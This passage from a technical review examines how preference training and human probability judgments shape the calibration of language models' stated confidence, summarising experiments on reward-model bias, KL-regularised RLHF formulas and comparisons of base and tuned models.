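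They tried the method on two tasks. In one, a neural network forecast rain from about ten years of Australian weather records, and in the other, a network forecast whether borrowers would repay their loans. Nizri and colleagues calibrated both by isotonic regression, which fits the outputs to observed frequencies and requires only that a higher output never receive a lower probability. This reduced ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. They then compared five versions of the forecasts:

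- the networks' original probabilities
- the calibrated probabilities
- the calibrated probabilities after inverse weighting
- the original probabilities after inverse weighting
- a control with numbers like those in the third version but with outcomes chosen at random.

Thirty people saw each version of the rain forecasts, and 35 saw each version of the loan forecasts. All were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and each judged 20 cases. In the rain task, they imagined planning an outdoor activity and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel it. In the loan task, they read the borrower's details, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the forecast and could then change their rating. After each case, they learned what had happened and rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

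Calibration alone hardly affected how closely people's decisions followed the forecasts. When Nizri and colleagues added inverse weighting to the calibrated forecasts, decisions correlated with the forecasts more strongly than in any other version. The difference was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with the inverse-weighted original probabilities in the loan task, which did nearly as well. Trust ratings, however, were lowest for the control with random outcomes and did not differ significantly among the other four versions.

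On this account, an extremised statement best serves a listener with an inverse-S curve, because they respond to 97% as they should respond to 90%. Raters with this curve might therefore find extremised answers more useful and reward them, which would teach the model to extremise its probabilities rather than compress them as the human curve does. But the trust ratings are evidence against this. People acted on the adjusted forecasts more consistently but did not say they trusted the model more, and preference training collects opinions of answers, which are closer to trust ratings than to decisions.

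The higher correlation can also be explained without an inverse-S curve. In the loan task, a final rating of 5 earned ten cents if the borrower repaid and cost ten cents if the borrower defaulted, while a rating of 4 earned or cost five cents. To maximise the expected bonus, a participant should have given a 5 whenever repayment was more likely than not and a 1 whenever it was less likely. Such ratings tend to correlate better with extremised forecasts than with calibrated ones, even if nobody distorts probabilities. The rain task offered no such bonus, but inverse weighting also spreads the forecasts further apart, which makes them easier to distinguish and could make people's responses more consistent.

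A high correlation does not show that people decided well. Nizri and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a 2022 study by Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues, which found that people made more accurate final decisions when an AI adviser appeared more confident than it should have been. This could be because people give advice too little weight. Overstatement would help such people when they act on a forecast immediately, but anyone who uses the number in a calculation or passes it on needs the calibrated probability.

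### What raters reward in chatbot answers

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues analysed the ranked answers that developers use for preference training, and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. They also found that users relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. The bias in the rankings is hard to interpret by itself, because a hedged answer may also be vaguer or less complete than the answer it was ranked against.

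In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had models write answers that varied in assertiveness. Raters underestimated the rate of factual errors in the more assertive answers. The paper also offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback disproportionately increases the assertiveness of a model's answers.

If Hosking and colleagues are right, a model could learn to sound confident even from raters who do not value confidence itself, because a rater who wants the true answer but has no time to check it may treat a confident tone as evidence that the answer is correct. But neither paper tested whether raters prefer a stated probability of "95%" to one of "80%", and the 2018 advice studies suggest that a dislike of hesitant phrases does not necessarily extend to numbers.

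### How reward models score stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested numerical confidence scores directly, using reward models instead of people. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Before each prompt, they added an instruction to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 for the accuracy or helpfulness of the response. They then added a random score to the end of each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low confidence.

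When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with high confidence, even if the answer was the worse one in the original pair. When Leng and colleagues attached high scores to the worse answers and low scores to the better ones, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they had without scores. Every reward model tested showed some bias toward high confidence, and the bias was weaker without the opening instruction. The bias also appeared in DPO-trained models, which score an answer implicitly by how much training has raised its probability.

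This bias does not directly reflect human taste. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models generally contains no explicit confidence scores, so raters had few chances to choose between a 9 and a 2. The reward models may instead have generalised from the assertive tone of preferred answers, or from the way people use scores out of ten in pretraining text.

The low scores were also very low. In one example from the experiment, sensible instructions for cleaning a car are followed by "Confidence: 2". A writer who rates an answer at 2 out of 10 is practically telling the reader to ignore it, and a careful human judge might object to that too. The experiment therefore leaves open whether reward models favour 95% over 80%. Like the comparison of 70% with 30%, it also leaves open whether they prefer high numbers or confident ones, because a high score for one's own answer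 is both. Researchers could separate the two by testing low probabilities, for example whether reward models favour "a 2% chance" over "a 10% chance" when 10% is correct.

Leng and colleagues then looked at the confidence scores that models give to their own answers. They compared two publicly available preference-trained models with the supervised versions they were trained from. One had been trained with DPO and the other with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method in RLHF. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the preference-trained models gave mostly very high scores, while the supervised versions used a wider range. Results were similar on five other sets of questions.

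In the main experiments, Leng and colleagues trained their own versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. The table gives results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA when it answered without explaining its reasoning. The fourth column is the sum of accuracy and ECE. This sum equals the average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level, and is an upper limit on that average otherwise.

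| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 92.6% | 0.59 |
| PPO, no confidence scores in training | 76.4% | 0.173 | 93.7% | 0.58 |
| PPO, with confidence scores in training | 77.5% | 0.222 | 99.7% | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89.1% | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 81.6% | 0.58 |

The first two rows show that the supervised model was already very overconfident before preference training, which is usually blamed for overconfidence. Ordinary PPO raised average confidence by only about one point, and accuracy rose by more, so ECE fell. Leng and colleagues write that PPO made calibration worse, but for Llama3-8B, ECE fell in 9 of the 12 combinations of question set and prompt. For Mistral-7B, the changes were small and went in both directions.

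The third row is the best evidence that reward models can push stated probabilities upward. Leng and colleagues asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, so the scores themselves could affect the reward. Average confidence rose to nearly 100%, and AUROC fell to 0.51, meaning the scores no longer helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary preference data contains few such scores, so this row doesn't show how much the bias affects a typical assistant.

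### Two fixes

The last two rows come from methods that Leng and colleagues designed to remove the bias. For PPO-M, which changes the reward model, they took pairs of answers from 12 public datasets, with up to about 2,500 pairs from each. Where the data included quality scores, they kept only pairs with a clear difference. They made two copies of each answer, one stating high confidence and the other low confidence. They then trained the reward model further to prefer high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse one.

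PPO-C keeps the original reward model and adjusts its scores. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, obtains a reward r for the rest, and compares this with m, a running average of recent rewards. The final reward is

r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that earns 3 by itself receives 5 if the model states full confidence and 1 if it states none. An answer that earns 0 receives −1 with full confidence and 1 with none.

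Both methods reduced ECE for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, with little change in accuracy. Large errors remained on other tests, such as TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. ECE there fell from 0.425 with ordinary PPO to 0.399 with PPO-M and 0.349 with PPO-C. Leng and colleagues report that AUROC improved as well, but for Llama3-8B's direct answers it rose on some question sets and fell on others. Much of the improvement in calibration thus came from lower confidence in general rather than better separation of right answers from wrong ones. Combining the two methods gave an ECE of 0.177 on CommonsenseQA, about the same as with ordinary PPO.

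The PPO-C formula also has a weakness that the Brier score avoids. Its reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so full confidence maximizes the expected reward whenever the answer is expected to score above the running average, even slightly, and zero confidence does so whenever it is expected to score below. A model fully optimized for this reward would use only the two ends of the scale. In the experiments, the adjustment instead lowered average confidence, which suggests that training stopped well before that point.

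Leng and colleagues checked whether the better-calibrated models gave worse answers in ordinary conversation. On MT-Bench, which scores replies out of ten, Llama3-8B got 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. Raising the strength of the adjustment in PPO-C from 0.5 to 2, the value in the formula, lowered ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.155 to 0.046, but also lowered the MT-Bench score slightly, from 8.03 to 7.87.

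The idea behind PPO-M also works for DPO, with better results. For a Mistral-7B model already trained with DPO, extra training on the pairs with confidence scores reduced ECE from 0.177 to 0.051 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.291 to 0.104 on TruthfulQA. Ordinary DPO on the same answers without the scores achieved part of this reduction, lowering ECE to 0.116 and 0.212. With the scores, AUROC rose on all six question sets, so the model's confidence became more informative as well as lower.

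PPO-M and its DPO version need no answer key, so they can be used for open-ended questions. But they tie confidence to whichever answer the dataset marks as better, which is not always the true one. If Hosking and colleagues are right that assertive answers seem more accurate than they are, the dataset will mark some wrong answers as better, and these methods will train the model to state them with high confidence.

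## How could preference training change a stated probability?

Before preference training, a model has some chance of writing each possible percentage, and training can only raise or lower those chances. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for teaching models to express confidence, starts from this fact. Scoring rules such as Brier's encourage a forecaster to report the right number, but a model produces a sequence of tokens, so training has to make their meaning match that number. Human judgment could affect the sequence in several ways, not all in the same direction.

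### Copying the numbers people write

The simplest way for a model to acquire a human distortion is to copy it from human text during pretraining. If people write "80%" about things that happen 90% of the time, a model that predicts their text well will do the same, and its stated probabilities will have the same log-odds slope as theirs. Preference training can then add to the effect, because it makes preferred answers more likely, along with any numbers in them.

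Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found signs of compression in the probabilities that models state. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. They had no outcomes to check, so they tested whether the answers obeyed the laws of probability. For example, this sum should be zero:

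P(rain) + P(cold without rain) − P(rain or cold)

The models' answers missed zero in the same pattern as people's do, and by more when a sum had two extra positive terms than when it had one. Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a theory called the Bayesian Sampler. On this theory, a person imagines N cases, counts how many fit, and blends the count with a prior expectation centred on 50%. If k is the strength of the prior, an event with an underlying probability θ gets an average estimate of

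(Nθ + k) / (N + 2k)

With N = 10 and k = 1, 90% becomes 83% and 10% becomes 17%. The sum above is then 1/12, or about 8 percentage points, instead of zero.

The sums alone do not prove compression. A model that added 8 points to every probability would miss zero by the same amount, because two of the additions would count as positive and one as negative. The larger models came closer to zero, so the distortion may shrink as models improve. All four models took instructions through a system message, as assistants do, so the experiment cannot separate the influence of pretraining text from that of later tuning.

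A model could also copy more crudely, with its stated confidence imitating the language of the training data instead of reflecting real uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence of this. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the training examples that influence stated confidence. They had open models answer factual questions and then give the probability that each answer was correct. For each response, they retrieved ten training examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the number given. They estimated an example's influence by checking whether training on it would change the model in a similar direction to training on the response.

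Examples about the topic had the greater influence 0.78 times as often as examples about confidence in OLMo 2 13B, and 1.42 times as often in the smaller OLMo 2 7B. Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. Later training, such as DPO, raised this ratio in some models and lowered it in others. These influence estimates are noisy, and they do not show whether an example pushed the stated number up or down.

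If a model copied a common number regardless of the question, its log-odds slope would be close to zero. A model that always wrote "90%" would be as compressed as possible, but toward 90% rather than the middle. On difficult questions, its overconfidence could be mistaken for extremisation.

### What raters would reward

Suppose instead that the numbers come from the raters' reactions. A rater learns whether a claim was true and dislikes a stated probability more the farther it was from the outcome. The following calculation is an illustration, not a measured fact about raters. Let the outcome y be 1 or 0, let r be the stated probability, and let the penalty be |y − r|^a. The constant a determines how much worse a large miss feels than a small one. If the claim is true with probability p, the expected penalty is

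p(1 − r)^a + (1 − p)r^a

For a above 1, this curve has a single lowest point, where a small change in r makes no difference:

p(1 − r)^(a−1) = (1 − p)r^(a−1)

Moving the terms in r to one side and taking logarithms gives

log-odds of r = (log-odds of p) / (a − 1)

When a is above 1, the best statement therefore has a log-odds slope of 1/(a−1). When a is 1, the expected penalty is a straight line in r, and when a is below 1, it is an arch. In both of these cases the penalty is lowest at one of the ends, so the best statement is 100% if the claim is more likely true than false, and 0% if it is more likely false.

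| a | Log-odds slope | Best statement for 10% | For 70% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ½ | 25% | 60% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 70% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.2% | 84% | 98.8% |
| 1 or less | no finite slope | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When a is 2, the penalty is the Brier score, so the model does best in that row by stating the probability it believes. Raters who find large misses especially bad train the model to compress its stated probabilities, while raters who treat a near miss as almost as bad as a large one train it to make them more extreme. Dietvorst's idea that each further unit of error bothers people less would put a below 1, if it held for probabilities as well as for point estimates.

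Raters who can't look up the outcome can only compare the statement with their own estimate. If their estimates are compressed with a slope of s, the best statement has a slope of s/(a−1). With s = ½ and a = 1.5, the compression and the raters' taste for boldness cancel, giving a slope of 1.

The calculation also assumes that training receives the size of each penalty. Most preference data consists of choices between two answers, which can lose this information. Suppose a claim is true 70% of the time, and a rater who knows the outcome always picks the stated probability closer to it. The rater picks the higher number whenever the claim is true, so it wins 70% of comparisons whatever the value of a, and "100%" beats "70%" as often as "80%" does. A reward model that learned from these choices would give "100%" the highest score. For a claim that is true 30% of the time, it would give "0%"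 the highest score. Even raters whose penalties match the Brier score could therefore teach extremisation, unless they choose less consistently when the penalties are close.

Some mistakes may also bother raters more than others. A missed tumour, for example, is worse than a false alarm. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, works out what happens when a training loss gives errors on true claims a weight of w₁ and errors on false claims a weight of w₀. The loss in question is cross-entropy, which would otherwise reward honest probabilities. The best report becomes

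r = w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p))

Weighting missed positives by w₁ and false alarms by w₀ adds ln(w₁/w₀) to the log-odds of every probability and leaves the slope at 1. If missing a tumour counts four times as much as a false alarm, 10% becomes 31%, 20% becomes 50% and 90% becomes 97%. Every probability rises, so the low ones move toward the middle while the high ones move away from it.

Gans argues that such weights may also reward a model less for learning fine distinctions, which would make its probabilities cluster more closely around their average. In Gans's analysis, this follows only under a condition that common choices of weights can violate. This clustering also differs from compression as a calibration error, because a forecaster who has learned less, and so says 60% and 40% where a better one says 90% and 10%, can still be right 60% of the time when saying 60%.

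### How optimisation changes the odds

Even if raters had no view about stated probabilities, the optimisation itself could change the model's confidence in its answers. The penalty that keeps RLHF close to its starting model, usually the supervised one, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, multiplied by a constant β. Ethayarajh and colleagues state the known solution to the trade-off between reward and penalty:

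tuned probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/β)

The sign ∝ means that one then rescales the results to add up to one. The rescaling cancels when two answers are compared, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show:

tuned log-odds of A over B = starting log-odds + (reward of A − reward of B)/β

A fixed gap in reward therefore adds a constant to the log-odds and leaves the slope at 1. If the rewards are equal, the odds do not change. If the gap equals β, the log-odds rise by 1, so a starting probability of 20% becomes 40%, 50% becomes 73% and 80% becomes 92%.

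The constant can be very large. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of a gap of 0.1 with β at 0.001, a value they describe as common. This adds 100 to the log-odds of A over B, which multiplies the odds by more than 10^43. A model tuned all the way to that solution would be practically certain of whichever answer scored higher, even if the difference in quality was small.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, ask whether a tuned model would reproduce the preferences of its raters. Without a penalty it would not, because the model that earns the highest average reward always gives the more popular of two answers, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. With the penalty, and with β at 1, the tuned model's log-odds are the sum of the starting model's and the raters'. If the starting model suggests coffee rather than tea 70%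 of the time, and 70% of raters prefer coffee, the tuned model will suggest coffee 84% of the time. It would match the raters only if the starting model had suggested each drink equally often.

This addition is the right way to combine two independent pieces of evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes RLHF in these terms, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the new evidence. An earlier paper is titled *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. But raters and models often rely on the same sources. If both lean toward an answer because the same encyclopedia supports it, tuning counts the encyclopedia twice. When the raters' log-odds equal the model's at every probability, the slope becomes 1 + 1/β, which is 2 when β is 1. Agreement between raters and model therefore produces extremisation, even if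 no rater favours confidence.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this bias "preference collapse". If the starting model gives one answer a 99% share against another, and only 30% of raters prefer that answer, it still has a 98% share after tuning. If its starting share is exactly 100%, no reward can bring the other answer back. Both results would occur even if the reward model represented the raters perfectly.

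Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the starting models' shares were mostly close to 0% or 100%, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in length may be the cause, since a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which usually makes a long text far less probable than a short one. That explanation would not apply to single letters in a multiple-choice test. They proposed a different penalty, which rewards variety so that the model can match its raters, and it reduced the mismatch by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. Matching raters does not ensure calibration, because if 70% of raters prefer a false answer, a model that matches them perfectly will give that answer 70% of the time.

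Some of the same researchers extended the argument to multiple-choice questions. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) propose that a model which learns to put nearly all its probability on the preferred answer in each training pair will also put nearly all of it on one of the letters A to D, whether or not that choice is right. This is plausible because the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens. If each pair appears with only one verdict, the loss is the same whether 30% of people would have disagreed or none. The prediction is about token probabilities, not the percentages a model writes.

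Real training only approximates these solutions. Developers usually stop long before the optimum, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that PPO and similar methods optimise substitutes for the exact objective. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent methods for training on checkable answers omit the KL penalty, so the objective no longer has a solution that spreads probability sensibly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a single answer to maximising average reward, and says the penalty only opposes this pressure. The formulas therefore predict the direction of a change better than its size.

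### A preference for familiar text

A reward can change the slope if it depends on how likely the starting model already was to write the answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters create such a reward because they like text that is typical. They cite research in psychology which found that people like what they have met before, and that text which is easy to process seems more truthful. They express the idea as

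reward = true quality + α × log(starting probability)

Substituting this into the solution for RLHF gives

tuned probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β)

Between two answers of equal quality, the log-odds slope is 1 + α/β, which is greater than 1 for any positive α, so a preference for typical text makes the model's choice between answers more extreme. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) prove in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* that, in general, adding the starting model's log-probability to the reward has the same effect as changing that model's temperature. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) uses the case without a separate measure of quality, where training just raises the starting probabilities to a power.

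To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured how likely two base models were to produce each answer. Within pairs, the more likely answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, and both were highly statistically significant.

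The measured α is hard to apply to a whole answer. If β were 1 and an α of 0.57 held for a short answer, the slope would be 1.57 and a starting probability of 80% would become 90%. But Zhang and colleagues measured probability per token, and the effect on a whole answer depends on its length and on the scale of the reward. Two equally correct answers may also differ in clarity or completeness. If clearer answers are also more typical, part of α reflects a reasonable preference for clarity, though training would still sharpen the model's choices.

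### From the odds of an answer to a written percentage

These results describe how likely a model is to give an answer. A written percentage is also an answer, and sharpening the probabilities of different percentages does not necessarily make the stated number more extreme. Suppose that a starting model, asked about a claim, writes "70%" 25% of the time, "80%" 40% of the time and "90%" 35% of the time. With a slope of 3, these shares become 13%, 52% and 35%. The model now writes "80%" more often, but the average stated number rises only from 81% to 82%.

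The average moves only if the reward depends on the number. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a formula for the change in the average of any feature of a model's output, which one can apply to the stated number:

change in average = covariance of the number with exp(reward/β) ÷ average of exp(reward/β)

Both the covariance and the average on the right describe the starting model. The covariance is positive if higher numbers tend to come with higher rewards. For example, if a model writes "70%", "80%" and "90%" equally often, and each step up adds β/2 to the reward, the average stated number rises from 80% to about 83%. For a claim where the model writes "10%", "20%" and "30%" equally often, the same bonus would raise the average from 20% to about 23%, toward the middle. The bias that Leng and colleagues found in reward models could produce this upward shift.

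If the reward doesn't depend on the stated probability at all, the exact solution to the training objective leaves the model writing the same probabilities beside the same answers. Training on checkable answers could then cause underconfidence. The reward makes right answers more common, so a larger share of the answers marked "70%" turn out to be right, but the model still marks them "70%".

Models can describe a varied distribution after losing the ability to sample from it. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state, it kept giving the same few, such as California and Texas. When they asked it for states with probabilities, the average over ten trials closely matched how often each state appears in a large body of pretraining text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports the same contrast,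 and traces the narrow sampling to the model's token probabilities and to its training as an assistant. According to *Sample What You Say* (2026), earlier work found that the narrowing grows at every stage of training after pretraining, while the descriptions remain correct. More extreme token probabilities are therefore not evidence that stated probabilities have also become more extreme. But the descriptions in the state example matched word frequencies, which are easier for a model to estimate than the probability that its own answer is true.

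### Training methods based on prospect theory

KTO and Humanline take their formulas from prospect theory, so they might seem the most likely to give a model human probability weights. Prospect theory measures gains and losses of money from a reference point. In place of money, KTO uses the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the tuned model to its probability under the starting model. The reference point is the average of this quantity over the model's own answers. Training is meant to move good answers above the reference point and bad ones below it. As with money, each further step away from the reference point counts for less. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power curve that Kahneman and Tversky used for money with a smoother S-shaped curve that is easier to optimise.

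KTO matched or outperformed DPO in models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that DPO and a common form of PPO belong to the same broad family of methods, whose value curves share features with the human one. These results don't show which way preference training would shift stated probabilities, because KTO leaves out the probability weighting curve, and the number in an answer affects training only if people's labels of good or bad depend on it.

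Humanline does use the weighting curve. Liu and colleagues build it into rejection sampling, a method for drawing from one distribution by discarding some samples from another. Take a token from a reference model, which is an earlier copy of the model in training. Divide the current model's probability for that token by the reference model's probability, and call the result q. Let M be an upper limit on q for all tokens. The rule rejects the token if

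q < M × B

where B is a random number between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution with constants γ and 1. When γ is 1, all values of B are equally likely, and the tokens that survive follow the current model's probabilities exactly. The γ of the 1992 weighting formula is below 1 for most people, which makes low values of B more common and the rule more lenient. A token whose q is a tenth of M survives 10% of the time when γ is 1, and 25% of the time when γ is 0.61.

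One can work out from this rule what it does to the odds. A token survives with probability (q/M)^γ, so the surviving tokens have

log-odds = reference log-odds + γ × (current log-odds − reference log-odds)

A γ below 1 compresses the change from the reference model's probability, not the probability itself. If both models give a token a 90% chance, the rule leaves it at 90%, whereas the 1992 curve for gains would give 90% a weight of 71%. The rule reduces the penalty on tokens that have become less likely during training, but it does not pull probabilities toward the middle.

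For actual training, Liu and colleagues check the ratio in both directions and keep rejected tokens in the text, but do not let the model learn from them. By replacing the random cutoffs with fixed ones, they prove that the clipping in PPO and its simpler relative GRPO is a special case of this procedure. Clipping stops a token from affecting training once its ratio leaves a fixed range, which prevents sudden large changes.

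The theorem is weaker evidence about human perception than it seems, because it does not show that ordinary clipping has the shape of the human curve. Clipping and the human-like rule belong to one family, but they are far apart in it. A Beta variable settles on one value inside its range only if its constants grow without limit, while human γ lies between 0 and 1.

Liu and colleagues then built a practical version that uses fixed cutoffs to keep the ratio between 0.22 and 4.48 and regularly updates the reference model to a recent copy of the model being trained. They tested whether it could make up for training on a fixed set of answers, which takes less computation than having the model write new ones throughout training. With the standard versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO, Llama3-8B-Instruct won 1.3 to 1.6 times as many comparisons against a strong model when it trained on new answers as when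 it trained on fixed ones. The humanline versions closed this gap using fixed answers of good quality, and humanline GRPO took less than a sixth of the time. In mathematics, humanline training let a small Qwen model collect new answers 64 times less often and still solve about 59% of the test problems, the same as with standard training.

Most of the improvement on ordinary instructions came from updating the reference model, but closing the gap completely also required clipping. The fixed clipping range does not depend on γ, and Liu and colleagues chose it because it worked well. The results show that humanline training is efficient, but they are weak evidence that the inverse-S curve is the reason.

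They are weaker still as evidence about stated probabilities. The theory takes a curve from gambles for money and applies it to how likely an answer seems to its reader. Changing how likely a model is to write "90%" does not make it write "80%" instead, unless training favours the lower number. Liu and colleagues judged their models by the quality of their answers and their accuracy in mathematics, and did not ask the models how confident they were.

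## How does calibration change from base models to tuned models?

If preference training sharpens a model's choice between answers, as the solution to the RLHF objective implies, an assistant should be more overconfident than its base model. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues found early signs of this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They mainly studied base models, but in a quick experiment they found that an assistant trained with RLHF was very miscalibrated. Dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests, so the assistant's log-odds between any two answers were about 2.5 times too large. On a yes-or-no question, that would turn a well-calibrated 70% into 89% and a well-calibrated 90% into 99.6%. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that no temperature could correct.

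OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 documented the effect in a commercial model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked assistants to write down a probability for their answers. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, these stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than the probabilities with which the models produced those answers, even after temperature scaling. Terranova and colleagues later found that the stated probabilities were the worse calibrated of the two in their 23 open models.

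### Base and tuned versions compared

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared the base and tuned versions of seven open models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. Expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.02 and 0.07 for the base models and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the tuned ones. For Gemma-3-12B, it rose from 0.02 to 0.53. Accuracy changed by at most three points in any pair, so nearly all of the increase in ECE came from higher confidence. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the average confidence of Gemma 3 models rose from about 40% to over 90%.

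A rough calculation turns the Gemma-3-12B result into a log-odds slope. The tuned model's accuracy was 40%, and adding its ECE gives an average confidence of about 93%. Suppose a calibrated model gives the most likely of ten options 40% and splits the rest evenly. The odds of that option against any other are then 6 to 1. Raising its probability to 93% makes the odds about 120 to 1, which multiplies the log-odds by 2.7. This is close to the factor of 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues needed to undo.

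These comparisons change both the model's training and the format of its input. A base model sees plain text, but a tuned model normally sees a chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns. To separate the two effects, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six tuned models with and without the template on MMLU, a test with four options per question that covers 57 subjects. The table gives the ECE of the token probabilities.

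| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Tuning alone added 13 percentage points to the average error, and the template added fewer than 3 more. The average Brier score worsened from 0.153 to 0.217 with tuning, and then to 0.232 with the template. Accuracy rose by almost five points over the two steps, which by itself should have improved the score.

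Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored the probabilities of all four options, but their figures are consistent only with scoring the option the model chose. With the template, Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time. If it had been certain of every choice, its ECE would have been 0.42 counting only the chosen options and 0.21 counting all four. The table shows 0.42, so this model was about as overconfident as its accuracy allowed.

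How much tuning harms calibration depends on the tuning recipe as well as the base model. Xiao and colleagues found that Meta's tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B was fairly well calibrated, but they measured an ECE of 0.195 for Tülu 3, which another group tuned from the same base model. *DiCal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B is well calibrated on MMLU before tuning and that its various tuned versions are significantly overconfident.

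### Confidence in the model's own answer

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence in each of the four options, one at a time, as a percentage or as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". For percentages, the average ECE was 0.39 in the base models, 0.55 in the tuned models without the template and 0.61 with it. A model that gave all four options 100% would score 0.75. For phrases, the averages were 0.34, 0.45 and 0.50.

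Tuning therefore made both token and stated probabilities worse, but the stated ones were already poor. A base model only continues text, so the percentage it writes when asked about its confidence may have little to do with its uncertainty. The good calibration of base models is limited to their token probabilities and how often they repeat an answer.

In a further experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. The models were more confident in the answer when it appeared to be their own, by an average of 18 percentage points when they stated confidence as a percentage and 27 when they used phrases. The effect also held for grade-school mathematics, common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model they tested, the gaps were 11 points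 with percentages and 22 with phrases.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that it had good reason to give it. In this experiment that inference would be wrong, because the researchers presented each of the four options as the model's own answer, including those it would never have chosen. Calibration improved when they moved the answer to the user's turn.

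The GPT-5.2 result compares two ways of asking, so it does not show how training changed that model's calibration. Outsiders can't measure that change without the base model, which developers rarely publish.

### Supervised tuning and preference training

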